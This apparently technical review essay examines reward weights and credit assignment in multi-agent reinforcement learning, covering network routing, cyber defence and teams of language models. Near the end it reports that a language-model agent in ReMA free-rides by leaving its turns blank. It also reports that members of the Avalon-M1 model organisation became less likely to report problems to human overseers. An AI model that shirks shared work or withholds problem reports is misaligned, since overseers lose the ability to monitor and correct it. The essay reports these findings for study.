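| Weight on the fairness penalty | Jain's index | Modified program | Unmodified Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 Mbps | 0.9 Mbps |
| 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 Mbps | 1.2 Mbps |
| 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 Mbps | 1.3 Mbps |
| 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 Mbps | 0.4 Mbps |

Fairness improved as the weight rose from 0.5 to 2. At 5 it fell sharply, and the program with the largest penalty for taking too much took the most. Two unmodified Auroras scored 0.901, so none of the penalties produced a fairer result than the original reward.

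Mbrice and Liu suggest that the program with a weight of 5 learned to speed up while it was alone on the link and no penalty applied, and then held its position. They didn't test the program without its head start, so this is a hypothesis. They also trained every program from a single random seed, so the collapse could have come from one unlucky training run.

Aurora earns 10 points for each packet per second of throughput. If the fairness penalty uses the same unit, even a weight of 5 cancels only half of the reward for throughput above the fair share. Ignoring the effects on latency and loss, taking more than half the link would then increase the total reward at every weight in the table. A test of this penalty would need to include weights above 10.

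The researchers also raised Aurora's weight on packet loss, originally 2,000. The index was 0.820 at 4,000, 0.873 at 8,000 and 0.832 at 16,000. They attribute the decline at 16,000 to the same cause as the collapse of the fairness penalty, but the throughputs don't fit that explanation. At 16,000 the modified program got 1.1 Mbps and the other got 2.4, so the modified program gave up too much bandwidth. At 4,000 it got 2.5 Mbps and the other got 1.1. If the trend between these results is real, the fairest weight is probably between 4,000 and 8,000, where the two programs would get equal throughput.

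The best weight also depended on the competing program. Against TCP CUBIC, the standard method, an unmodified Aurora got 9.5 times as much throughput as CUBIC. A loss weight of 8,000 reduced this to 5.2 times. The fairness penalty with a weight of 2, which had been the best of the four against another Aurora, increased it to 13 times.

### When doing nothing scores best

An older experiment shows a simpler failure. Nguyen (2018), in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, tested six sets of weights on a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. The agent loses a point for each time step, each backward acceleration and each forward acceleration, and each kind of penalty has its own weight. An episode ends after 100 steps if the car has not escaped.

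With three of the six settings, the agent learned never to use the engine. All three gave time a weight of zero. Doing nothing was therefore the best policy because it incurred no penalty, and the agent had learned correctly.

Nguyen concludes that the agent may do nothing if the weight on time is too low. Nguyen tested only one low weight, zero, but arithmetic supports the conclusion for other low weights too. Suppose escaping takes 60 steps with the engine on throughout, time has a weight of w, and both kinds of acceleration have a weight of 1 − w. Escaping costs 60w + 60(1 − w) = 60 points, while waiting costs 100w. Escaping is better only if w is above 0.6, so even with equal weights the agent would learn to stay where it is.

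Nguyen also tested a submarine agent that could collect a treasure worth 1 in 3 moves, 26.25 in 5 moves or 100 in 7 moves. Weighted sums led the agent to the first or the last, but no positive weights could select the middle one because it lies in a concave part of the Pareto front. The agent did collect the middle treasure under a rule that treated all treasures above a threshold as equally good.

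### When the weights hardly matter

Some rewards still work after large changes to their weights. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies, most of them to move a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press the button whose colour matched a display. The reward combined a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the finger's distance from it and, in some versions, a penalty for muscular effort.

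Without the effort penalty, changing the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 made hardly any difference. This is a hundredfold range, although the paper describes it as three orders of magnitude. Any bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 also gave a 100% success rate. The largest bonuses only slowed learning, which took 12 million training steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100.

The likely reason is that the two terms don't conflict. Moving the finger towards the button both reduces the distance penalty and brings the finger closer to earning the bonus, so the terms' relative weights matter little. Both terms are still necessary. With only the distance penalty, the arm approached the buttons but failed to press them properly, and with only the bonus, it usually pressed just one of the four.

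Effort conflicts with reaching the button, and its weight mattered much more than the distance and bonus weights. With effort weights above 10, the arm failed the task under three of the four effort measures, and in some cases it did not move at all. Throughput and security risk conflict similarly in the two-link network, so the tolerance that Selder and colleagues found for changes in the distance and bonus weights is a poor guide to how sensitive results are to the incident weight.

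In another single-agent experiment, small weight changes appeared to have large effects. Li (2026), in *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, trained a program to divide a satellite's bandwidth among 19 beams and changed one reward weight at a time by 20%. Raising the penalty for switching added 157 Mbps under one traffic pattern and 130 Mbps under another. These were the largest gains from three rounds of tests, and results varied widely between training runs, so chance may account for some of these gains.

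Li also compared nearly constant weights with weights that changed during training to suit the traffic. The nearly constant weights yielded 342 Mbps, while the changing weights averaged 103 Mbps. The proposed explanation is that the agent cannot learn to predict its return while the reward keeps changing. This can't be the whole explanation, because limiting the changes to one every 1,000 steps lowered the result to 35 Mbps, compared with 83 Mbps when they were unrestricted.

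### Security weights in teams

No published experiment appears to have varied only the security weight in a team of cooperating routers. The closest studies address parts of the question.

Some designs use a threshold instead of a weight for the main security decision. In *Blockchain-Enabled Routing for Zero-Trust Low-Altitude Intelligent Networks*, Jia, He and colleagues (2026) train a team of drones to relay data quickly and reliably. The system rates each drone's trustworthiness and cuts off any drone whose rating falls below the threshold, so high throughput cannot compensate for a low rating.

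*Multi-UAV Trajectory Design for Fair and Secure Communication* (2024) trains one drone to send data while another jams an eavesdropper. The paper warns that weighting the penalties for breaking flight constraints too heavily may harm both secrecy and the drones' ability to reach their destination, but it doesn't support this with results for different weights.

*Secure Route Planning Using Dynamic Games with Stopping States* (2020) varies the cost of security in a calculated game between one defender and one attacker. The defender is more likely to take the shortest path when the cost of travel is high and the cost of a security loss is low. Changing these costs changes the probability of each route, whereas changing the weight in the two-link example replaces one fixed policy with another. The difference arises because the attacker also chooses where to strike, so a predictable defender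 would be easier to attack.

The closest experiment with a learning team is a road safety simulation in *Mode 0* (Jiang and Gu, 2026), in which ten vehicles share radio channels. Five send safety messages and five send other data, and each vehicle learns its own policy. In a test with five channels, Jiang and Gu raised the weight on signal quality for the other data from 0.3 to 1.0. Delivery of safety messages rose from 93.5% to 93.9%, and delivery of other data rose from 96.1% to 96.3%, so the weight had no measurable effect.

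The shortage of channels explains much of this result. Five safety vehicles fill all five channels, so every vehicle with other data has to share a channel with one of them, whatever the weights are.

With seven channels, the team could reserve five for safety messages, which would deliver all of them but only 68.1% of the other data. At the original weights, it learned to share the channels instead, delivering 97.3% of safety messages and 98.0% of other data. Compared with reserving channels, sharing lowered safety delivery by 2.7 percentage points and raised other delivery by 29.9 points. If delivery of other data counts 0.3 times as much as safety delivery, sharing is better by 0.3 × 29.9 − 2.7, or about 6.3 points.

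On this simplified accounting, the switch point is a weight of 2.7/29.9, or about 0.09, below which reserving the channels scores higher. Jiang and Gu did not vary the weight with seven channels, and the increase they tried with five would have moved it further from this switch point. Reducing the weight to 0.05 with seven channels would be a more informative test.

A team's reward can also contain a weight that sets how much each agent's own results count compared with everyone's. *Optimizing Online Matching for Ride-Sourcing Services with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) varied this weight for agents that match passengers with drivers. The agents performed better and more consistently as the weight on their own rewards increased.

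## What a shared reward does to each agent's learning

When every agent receives the team's total reward as its own, no agent can gain by harming the team. But that total also depends on what the other agents do, so each agent has trouble learning which of its own actions helped.

### Braess's paradox

Braess's paradox, in which an extra path slows everyone down, shows what can go wrong when each packet follows its own lowest-cost route instead. In the test in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, six packets travel from A to B at each step, either through nodes C and D or through nodes E and F. The cost of a node to each packet depends on x, the number of packets using it:

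- C and F cost 50 + x.
- D and E cost 10x.

With three packets on each route, each packet pays 53 + 30 = 83. Now suppose the operator adds a node G, which costs 10 + x and lets packets cross from E to D. If each packet switches whenever another route is cheaper for it, the costs change as follows:

| Packets on C–D | Packets on E–F | Packets on E–G–D | Cost on each route in use | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
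| 3 | 3 | 0 | 83, 83 | 83 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 93, 82, 81 | 87.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 92, 92, 92 | 92 |

One packet leaves E–F for the new route and saves 2, but it adds 10 to the cost of each of the three packets already using D. Another packet then leaves C–D and saves 1 but raises the total for all six by 28. Every route now has a cost of 92 and no packet can do better by switching alone, so each packet's cost is 9 higher than before the operator added G.

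If the shared reward is minus the total cost, the first switch lowers every router's reward from −498 to −524, so learning discourages it. In the experiment, router A learned to send about half its packets each way, and router E learned to send nothing through G. The paper treats this as the optimal policy, with a cost of 83. But a cost of 83 requires exactly three packets on each side at every step. If A chooses a side for each packet independently, the split varies and the average cost is 88.5, which is still below 92.

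A real network also has to deliver the shared reward to every router. The simulation did this instantly, which the paper describes as unrealistic. In a more realistic version, each router regularly broadcast the trip times of the packets that had reached it, and every router added up the broadcasts it received. This delayed the rewards, but the results were about the same.

### Noise from the other agents

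Suppose N agents each add independent random variation with standard deviation σ to the shared reward. One of them is choosing between two actions whose average results differ by δ. If it tries each action on half of n steps and compares the two averages, the variance of the difference is:

Nσ²/(n/2) + Nσ²/(n/2) = 4Nσ²/n

The agent can begin to detect the difference when δ is as large as the standard deviation of this estimate, which gives:

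n ≈ 4Nσ²/δ²

If δ is 0.1σ, an agent on its own needs about 400 steps, while an agent in a team of 100 needs about 40,000. Even then, it has a 16% chance of ranking the two actions in the wrong order. Reducing that chance to about 2% takes four times as many steps.

All 100 agents can learn from the same 40,000 steps, as long as they vary their actions independently. Using the team's average reward instead of its total doesn't reduce the number of steps needed, because averaging shrinks δ and the noise by the same factor. An agent that tries one of the actions on only 5% of steps needs about five times as many steps.

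The noise is also worse if it isn't independent across agents. When a burst of traffic hits every router at once, the standard deviation of the total can grow in proportion to N instead of the square root of N. A team of 100 would then need 4 million steps instead of 40,000. For routers that make a decision every 5 milliseconds, that is more than five and a half hours instead of 200 seconds.

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured how the noise in an agent's learning updates grows with team size when language models answer school mathematics problems together. Each agent writes an answer, a router picks one, and the team earns 1 point if that answer is correct. The paper compares this shared reward with a signal that, like a difference reward, subtracts an estimate of what the team would have earned without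 the agent. For one of the agents' roles, updates based on the shared reward were about 2.4 times as noisy as those based on the comparison signal in a team of three, 6.7 times in a team of six and 11 times in a team of nine.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that both signals push each agent in the right direction on average, so they differ only in noise. To see whether the noise affects learning, they trained teams of nine that contained identical copies of one agent and gave each copy a different signal. They repeated this at several learning rates, which set the size of each update. The table shows the average change in accuracy and how many copies collapsed (ended more than 5 percentage points below their starting accuracy).

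| Learning rate | Change with shared reward | Change with less noisy signal | Collapsed with shared reward | Collapsed with less noisy signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 points | +4.6 points | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 points | +4.9 points | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 points | +8.3 points | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 points | −7.5 points | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

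An agent learning from a noisy signal needs to take small steps, because a large step in the wrong direction can undo what it has learned. At the three lowest learning rates, the copy with the less noisy signal beat the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. But in teams of three, the less noisy signals showed no advantage in training. These agents also answer separately and never see each other's work, so the experiment leaves out the difficulties of coordination.

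### Rare penalties with large weights

A large weight on a rare event adds much more noise than its average effect suggests. A penalty of 1,000 points that occurs with probability 0.001 averages 1 point per step, but its standard deviation is:

1000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

Under a shared reward, every agent receives this noise, including agents whose actions don't affect the penalty. Suppose an agent is choosing which of two queues to serve first, and the better choice earns 1 more point per step. The table shows how many steps it takes to detect that difference under three penalties with the same average, assuming the penalty is the only source of noise.

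| Penalty | Probability per step | Standard deviation | Steps if one agent can incur the penalty | Steps if each of 100 agents can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 36 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 32 | 4,000 | 400,000 |

Doubling the weight on incidents doubles the noise they add to the reward. Once that noise dominates, agents need four times as many steps to learn any choice that doesn't affect incidents. Learning to avoid incidents takes about as long as before, because the effect of the agents' actions on the incident term doubles along with the noise. If agents are slow to learn about a rare incident, raising its weight is therefore unlikely to help.

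In the two-link network, if throughput enters the reward every 5 milliseconds, an exchange rate of 5 Mbps per daily incident requires a penalty of 86.4 million points per incident. Under "selective", with 6 incidents a day, the incident term has a standard deviation of about 51,000 points per step. Detecting the benefit of a choice that adds 15 Mbps without changing the number of incidents would take about 46 million steps, or 2.7 days. If there are ten routers and one router's choice adds only 1.5 Mbps, that router would need 100 times as long, or about 267 days. Penalizing estimated risk at every step would avoid most of this noise.

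### Lazy and selfish agents

Researchers call an agent lazy if it contributes little but still receives the team's reward, and selfish if it raises its own local reward in a way that hurts the team. Both words describe learned behavior and don't imply any motive.

One cause of laziness is the noise described above. If an agent's effect on the total is too small to detect, training gives it little useful direction. It can also happen because another agent learned the task sooner. Suppose one router already carries the traffic alone and the team earns 10. A second router raises this to 14 if it helps well and lowers it to 7 if it helps badly. If it helps well with probability q, helping is better than doing nothing when:

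14q + 7(1 − q) > 10, so q > 3/7, or about 43%

A beginner agent that helps well 30% of the time lowers the team's average reward from 10 to 9.1, so under the shared reward it learns to do nothing. It then stops practicing, and the team stays at 10 when it could have earned 14.

An idle agent may have learned the right policy. Doing nothing would be right for the second router if it could never raise the team's reward above 10. A designer can test this by training the second router until it is good at helping, then checking whether the team earns more reward with it than without it.

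Local rewards remove much of the noise but can make agents selfish. In Braess's network, the first packet to switch lowers its own cost by 2 but raises the other packets' total cost by 28, and a reward based on that packet's own cost would count only the 2. Ben-Gal and Tong give an example in which a router picks one agent's answer 80% of the time and another's 20% of the time. If both answers are correct and only the chosen agent earns the point, the favoured agent averages 0.8, although the team would score just as well without it. That agent can earn more by being picked more often, even if the team's accuracy stays the same. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this kind of reward pushes each agent partly towards taking reward from the others.

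### Mixing shared and local rewards in routing

Since both kinds of reward have drawbacks, several researchers have combined them. In *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020) tested seven rewards on three simulated networks, with ten training runs for each combination. Each learning router divides its traffic among several paths. The goal is to minimize the share of capacity in use on the busiest link.

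The shared reward is 1 minus the load on the busiest link in the network. The "direct" local reward depends only on the links attached to the router, and the "basin" local reward depends on every link the router can send traffic over, including distant ones. The other four rewards add a local reward to the shared one. In two of them the local reward keeps a weight of 1, and in the other two its weight fades during training. The table shows the percentage of runs in which learning converged.

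| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Direct local | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Basin local | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Shared + direct local | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Shared + basin local | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Shared + fading direct local | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Shared + fading basin local | 90% | 90% | 50% |

With ten runs per cell, small differences could easily be due to chance. On the simple network, 30% and 50% differ by only two runs, but a gap as large as 30% to 90% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Over all three networks, 7 of 30 runs converged with the shared reward, 12 with each local reward alone, and 23 with the shared reward plus a fading basin reward.

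The direct local reward failed because it covered only the links attached to each learning router. In most of the failed runs that Mao and colleagues examined on the simple network, the busiest or least busy link was one of two that left a router with no learning agent. The nearest learning router could send traffic over those links, but its reward ignored them. The researchers therefore added the direct local reward to the shared one. They then devised the basin reward as a simpler way to cover both nearby and distant links.

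The shared reward may have done badly partly because it depends on a single link. If a router sends no traffic over the busiest link, small changes in its policy don't affect the reward. A shared reward that added up the delays on every link would give such a router more to learn from, so the 30% is not a good estimate for weighted sums in general.

Adding a local term also means that the agents maximise a mixture the operator didn't ask for. Fading the local weight brings the reward back to the operator's goal. But many learning algorithms reuse stored experience, and the stored rewards no longer match the formula once the weight has changed. Mao and colleagues found the results sensitive to how fast the weight faded and how much experience was stored, and recommended constant weights as the easier option. They call their experiments preliminary, and report that combining their rewards with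 other techniques could raise convergence to almost 100% on all three networks, so the low figures partly reflect the learning method.

More recent work on routing found a much smaller difference. LOGGIA, the method that Boltres and colleagues developed for routers with delayed information, can give router i a blend of the two rewards:

Ri = (1 − λ) × local reward of router i + λ × shared reward

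The shared reward is the amount of data the whole network delivers in a step. The local reward gives credit for each delivered packet to up to three routers on its path. This credit is proportional to the packet's size and shrinks by 20% with each hop back from the destination. The system spreads the penalty for a dropped packet in the same way.

Boltres and colleagues compared λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 and found that the trained routers delivered nearly the same amount of data with all three. Including some local reward helped slightly on a network of 5 routers and on networks of 6 to 10. The shared part of the reward counts every delivery in the network and is usually larger than the local part, so setting λ to 0.5 doesn't necessarily give the two equal influence.

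Several features of LOGGIA may explain why the choice mattered so little. The teams were small, which limits the noise from other agents. All the routers use the same neural network, so each update draws on every router's experience. The routers also begin by imitating a standard shortest-path method, so none has to learn alongside partners that behave at random. The memory requirements of multi-agent training kept the researchers from using it on their 27-router network, so the result may not hold for larger teams.

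### A local reward that left out the users

Replacing a shared reward with local ones can also drop a goal by accident. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) uses CAGE 4, in which five agents each defend part of a simulated network. Four defend 16 computers each, and the fifth defends 48. The standard reward is shared, so a successful attack on one part of the network lowers the reward of every agent, including those that could not have prevented it.

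Dudman and Bull gave each agent a reward based only on its own part of the network. This segment reward falls as attacker sessions increase and as services become less reliable, with unreliability counting double on industrial machines. Unlike the shared reward, it doesn't depend on whether ordinary users can reach the services they need, partly because the software that calculated it had no access to the simulated users' behaviour. It also omits the penalty for restoring a computer and doesn't account for which parts of the network matter most at each stage of the mission.

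The researchers then scored all the agents on the original shared reward:

| Defenders | Reward in training | Average score per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No defensive actions | – | −6,650 |
| Standard agents, with action waiting | Segment | −6,300 |
| Random actions | – | −5,150 |
| Standard agents | Shared | −2,825 |
| TERLA, trained separately for each part | Segment | −2,773 |
| TERLA, one policy for every part | Segment | −2,048 |

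Standard agents with the segment reward did worse than agents that acted at random. They restored computers and blocked traffic more often than agents with the shared reward, and both actions can cut users off. Dudman and Bull suggest that the segment reward captured too little of the real goal, particularly users' access. But these agents also differed in their use of action waiting, which withholds new observations from an agent while its previous action is still in progress, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the damage came from the reward alone.

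TERLA, the researchers' own method, did well with the same segment reward. Its agents cannot block traffic and can restore only the computer that appears most compromised. These restrictions probably made the missing terms less important, because the agents had fewer ways to disrupt users. The researchers say that TERLA agents need the more specific rewards to learn successfully, but their comparison doesn't include TERLA agents trained on the shared reward.

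### Teams of language models

Lazy agents also appear in teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding under a shared reward among five recurring failures. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail an earlier system called ReMA, in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and another carries out the steps. Both agents use the same underlying model with different instructions, and every turn of their dialogue receives the same reward, based on the final answer.

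To measure each agent's influence, the researchers stopped the model from attending to one step of the dialogue and recorded how much the next step changed. The influence of the agent that carries out the planner's steps rose slightly at the start of training, then fell almost to zero. This agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written. Accuracy on one test fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. An instruction against trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the agent's influence stayed below its level before training.

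Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training formula, which divides each dialogue's contribution by its number of turns. If a two-turn dialogue and a six-turn dialogue both reach the right answer, each turn of the short one gets three times as much weight. Dialogues with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so training reinforces them more strongly. The researchers say the formula also favours short dialogues when both fail, but this doesn't seem to follow, because dividing by fewer turns also penalises a short failure more heavily.

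Removing the division did not solve the whole problem. On a set of olympiad questions, a version with neither the division nor a measure of each step's influence scored 45.3%, while the full method, which includes that measure, scored 52.3%. The shared reward gave a blank turn the same credit as a useful one, so it probably contributed to the laziness too.

A larger experiment shows that a team can still learn from one shared reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation, with a chief executive that can hire up to eight specialists. All the members are copies of the same model, and each receives the same credit for the organisation's result, whatever it contributed. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 tests not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average includes the model working alone and in organisations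 of different sizes. After training, organisations with eight specialists beat the model working alone on 12 of the 16 tests and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16.

Several features of the design reduce the problems of a shared reward. Each update uses at least 200 groups of 16 attempts and compares each attempt with others at the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks add less noise. Because the members share one set of weights, a specialist that does little in one attempt still improves from what other members do in other attempts. A time limit makes parallel work worthwhile. A hand-set penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allows encourages the model to hire them, but can't ensure that each one does useful work.

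Much of the benefit also came from the extra computation. A single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the improvement, although it took about three times as long. But Zarov and colleagues found signs of better teamwork. Members reviewed each other's work in 40% of attempts at the start of training and 67% by the end.

Like the segment rewards in CAGE 4, the organisation's reward was incomplete, as it did not reward members for reporting problems to human overseers. The model almost always refused to take harmful actions throughout training, but in two of three test scenarios the organisation's members became less likely to report problems. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the missing reward caused this decline, though they did not test that explanation.

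## Dividing credit among agents when the reward has several terms

Under a shared reward, a router that helped and a router that got in the way receive the same score. The difference reward instead scores each agent on how much its own action changed the result. If G is the team's reward, agent i receives:

D_i = G(what happened) − G(the same, but with agent i taking a default action)

The default is a fixed action, such as dropping the packet, and the other agents' actions stay the same. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call their version the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never existed.

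Agent i's action affects only the first term, because the second term replaces that action with the default. Switching to an action that raises D_i by 8 points would also raise G by 8 points, so an agent can't gain by harming the team.

Anything the other agents contribute independently of agent i appears in both terms of the difference reward and cancels. In the earlier calculation, an agent working alone needed about 400 steps to detect the effect of an action, but an agent in a team of 100 needed about 40,000. If the agents' contributions simply add up, the difference reward reduces this to about 400 again.

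The argument requires the second term to be independent of the agent's action, which is harder to ensure when actions have later effects. For example, a packet that a router sends now changes the queues that other routers face later. Wolpert and Tumer remove everything the action affects, including its later effects, although in practice they could only approximate this. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which removes one language model at a time from a team, also requires that the comparison not depend on what the removed agent did.

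If G is a weighted sum, the subtraction works term by term:

D_i = w1 × D_i(throughput) − w2 × D_i(latency) − w3 × D_i(loss) − w4 × D_i(security cost)

The weights and exchange rates stay the same. A designer can also see how much of a router's credit comes from throughput and how much from incidents.

### Three routers and two default actions

Suppose routers A, B and C each have one stream of traffic, which they can send over a risky link or a protected one. The risky link carries 40 Mbps in total with one stream and 80 with two, but only 90 with three because of congestion. Each stream on it brings 2 incidents a day. The protected link carries 20 Mbps per stream and brings no incidents. The reward is throughput minus 5 for each daily incident.

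| Streams on the risky link | Total throughput | Incidents a day | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 Mbps | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 80 Mbps | 2 | 70 |
| 2 | 100 Mbps | 4 | 80 |
| 3 | 90 Mbps | 6 | 60 |

Suppose all three routers use the risky link. If the default is "drop the packet", the comparison is a network with only B's and C's streams, which has 80 Mbps and 4 incidents. A's stream adds 10 Mbps and 2 incidents, so A's credit is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0. If the default is "use the safe link", the comparison network has 100 Mbps and 4 incidents. A's use of the risky link then loses the team 10 Mbps and adds 2 incidents, so A's credit is −10 − 5 × 2 = −20.

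| A's choice, with B and C on the risky link | Team reward | A's credit, default "drop the packet" | A's credit, default "use the safe link" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky link | 60 | 0 | −20 |
| Protected link | 80 | 20 | 0 |

With either default, the protected link is 20 points better for A, as it is for the team. The default changes only what a credit of zero means. With "drop the packet", zero means that A's traffic adds nothing overall. With "use the safe link", it means that A's choice is no better than the safe link. The credits need not add up to the team's reward. When all three routers use the risky link, "drop the packet" gives each of them 0, although the team earns 60.

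In this example, the difference reward removes the variation that A's action doesn't affect but keeps the variation caused by congestion, which changes the value of A's choice. When A uses the protected link, the team earns 60, 70 or 80, depending on B and C, but A's credit with "drop the packet" is always 20. When A uses the risky link, its credit is 30 if at most one other router is there and 0 if both others are, which is a wider range than the team reward's 60 to 80.

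The default can also affect how well agents learn. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 60 agents choosing which nights of the week to go to a bar that is unpleasant when nearly empty or too full. They tried three defaults: going on no nights, going every night, and an average of all possible choices. The average worked well in every version of the problem. The "every night" default worked badly when agents went out once or twice a week, but did as well as the average when they went out six times. This suggests choosing a default close to what an agent typically does.

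Practical considerations may favor "drop the packet" as the default. With that default, a router can work out its credit knowing only how its traffic affected the links it used. With "use the safe link", it also has to estimate what would have happened on a link it didn't use. If the action is a continuous quantity, such as a sending rate, there may be no obvious default. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's own past actions.

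### When the credit is zero

Difference rewards give little guidance if the team's reward depends only on the busiest link, as it did in the routing study by Mao and colleagues. Suppose three links are 90%, 60% and 40% full, and a router can only move traffic between the last two. The busiest link stays at 90% unless the router pushes one of its own links above that level, so the router otherwise gets zero credit. This score is accurate and better than a noisy one, but the router learns nothing from it about balancing its own links before they become the bottleneck.

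The problem is worse when two links are both 90% full. Relieving only one leaves the maximum link utilization at 90%, so no router earns credit for doing it, even though the team would benefit if routers relieved both.

Redundancy has a similar effect. If two routers each deliver a copy of the same packet, removing either copy changes nothing, so neither router gets credit. In the opposite case, a task needs several agents at once, and one agent's effort achieves nothing until the others join. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, describes a 2016 method called D++ that adds imaginary copies of an agent to see whether more agents like it would help.

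The difference reward doesn't remove the trap in the relay game either. When the other routers' actions are fixed, it ranks a router's actions in the same order as the shared reward, so it is still a Nash equilibrium for all the routers to play safe.

### Wolpert and Tumer's routing experiments

Wolpert and Tumer tested their method on simulated networks of 5 to 18 routers, with 20 runs for each result. For each destination, a router sent all its traffic over one link. The cost of passing through a router rose with its recent load, and the aim was to minimise the total cost for all packets. To choose a link, a learning router looked up the most similar situation in its memory and assumed it would earn the same credit again.

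The credit was coarser than the formula for D_i because every router handling traffic for the same destination received the same credit. It compared the total cost with the cost if all of that traffic were removed.

The baseline was an idealised shortest-path method that knew the recent load on every router, information no real network could provide. The table shows the average cost per packet on two networks, before and after adding links that could trigger Braess's paradox.

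| Network and traffic | Shortest path, before → after | Learning routers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, load 1 | 55.5 → 31.0 | 55.6 → 31.0 |
| Hex, load 3 | 66.5 → 73.0 | 66.7 → 64.5 |
| Hex, load 4 | 72.0 → 87.4 | 72.3 → 73.4 |
| Ray, load 4 from each source | 165.4 → 197.7 | 166.0 → 165.6 |
| Ray, load 6 from each source | 186.7 → 205.1 | 187.4 → 191.6 |

In light traffic, both methods made good use of the new link. In heavier traffic, the new links greatly increased the cost of shortest-path routing, while the learning routers mostly used them sparingly or not at all. Wolpert and Tumer report that shortest-path costs were up to 32% higher than those of the learning routers, but their tables include a larger gap of 41% on a small network in the lightest traffic (8.35 compared with 5.93).

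These results are weaker evidence for difference rewards than they look. A version of the method with full knowledge of the loads chose the link in about half of the decisions, as a stand-in for a better learning algorithm. Without that help, the learning routers did about as well as shortest-path routing on the Hex network and worse on Ray. The experiments also didn't include routers trained on a shared reward, so they show that considering other traffic works better than ignoring it, but not that difference rewards work better than shared ones.

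### COMA, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO

To calculate a difference reward exactly, a designer needs a formula for G or a simulator that can rerun the same moment once per agent. Since 2018, researchers have mostly either used neural networks to estimate the comparison or tried to avoid it. Four methods from this period are still the usual starting points.

**COMA** (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) trains a critic, a network that predicts the team's return for any joint action. An agent's credit is the prediction for what it did, minus the average prediction over everything it might have done:

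credit = Q(chosen action) − Σ (probability of action b) × Q(action b)

The other agents' actions are the same in every prediction. In the three-router example, suppose B and C are on the risky link, and A chooses that link 75% of the time. If the critic correctly predicts 60 for the risky link and 80 for the protected one, the weighted average is 65. A's credit is −5 for the risky link and +15 for the protected link, and the gap is again 20. COMA is a difference reward whose default is the agent's own usual behaviour. It needs no extra simulation, but it depends on predictions for actions the agent did not take.

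**VDN** (value decomposition networks) gives each agent its own estimate of how good each action is, and trains the estimates so that their sum matches the team's return:

Q_total = Q_A + Q_B + Q_C

The sum is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate, so agents can act separately after training. But a sum can't represent congestion. If the three routers choose links at random, each router's estimate in the best-fitting sum is 2.5 points higher for the risky link than for the protected one. All three then choose the risky link and earn 60, but the team would have earned 80 if only two had chosen it.

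**QMIX** allows more complicated combinations, as long as raising one agent's estimate never lowers the total. This is the monotonicity condition:

∂Q_total / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX can also combine the estimates differently depending on the state of the whole system (*SACHI*, 2026). The condition still lets each agent choose its own best action, which is VDN's main advantage. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes QMIX as able to represent everything VDN can and more. But an agent's ranking of its actions can't depend on what the others are doing at that moment. For example, router A should prefer the risky link if at most one other router is using it and the protected link if both others are, but QMIX can't represent that reversal.

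**MAPPO** (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) gives every agent the same credit instead of dividing it. Its critic uses information from the whole system to predict the return from the current situation before the agents act. Each agent's policy then changes, in steps of limited size, according to how far the result was above or below the prediction. If the critic predicts 70 and the return is 80, all three routers receive +10. Subtracting the prediction removes noise from the situation, such as a busy hour, but not from the other agents' simultaneous choices.

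### How they compare in recent tests

No method does best on every task. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared 11 algorithms, including COMA, QMIX and MAPPO, on fully cooperative tasks such as warehouse work and cooking. They found that many methods that had led on two popular video-game benchmarks can do worse than standard methods on these tasks, and that some of the tasks remain very hard even for the leading methods.

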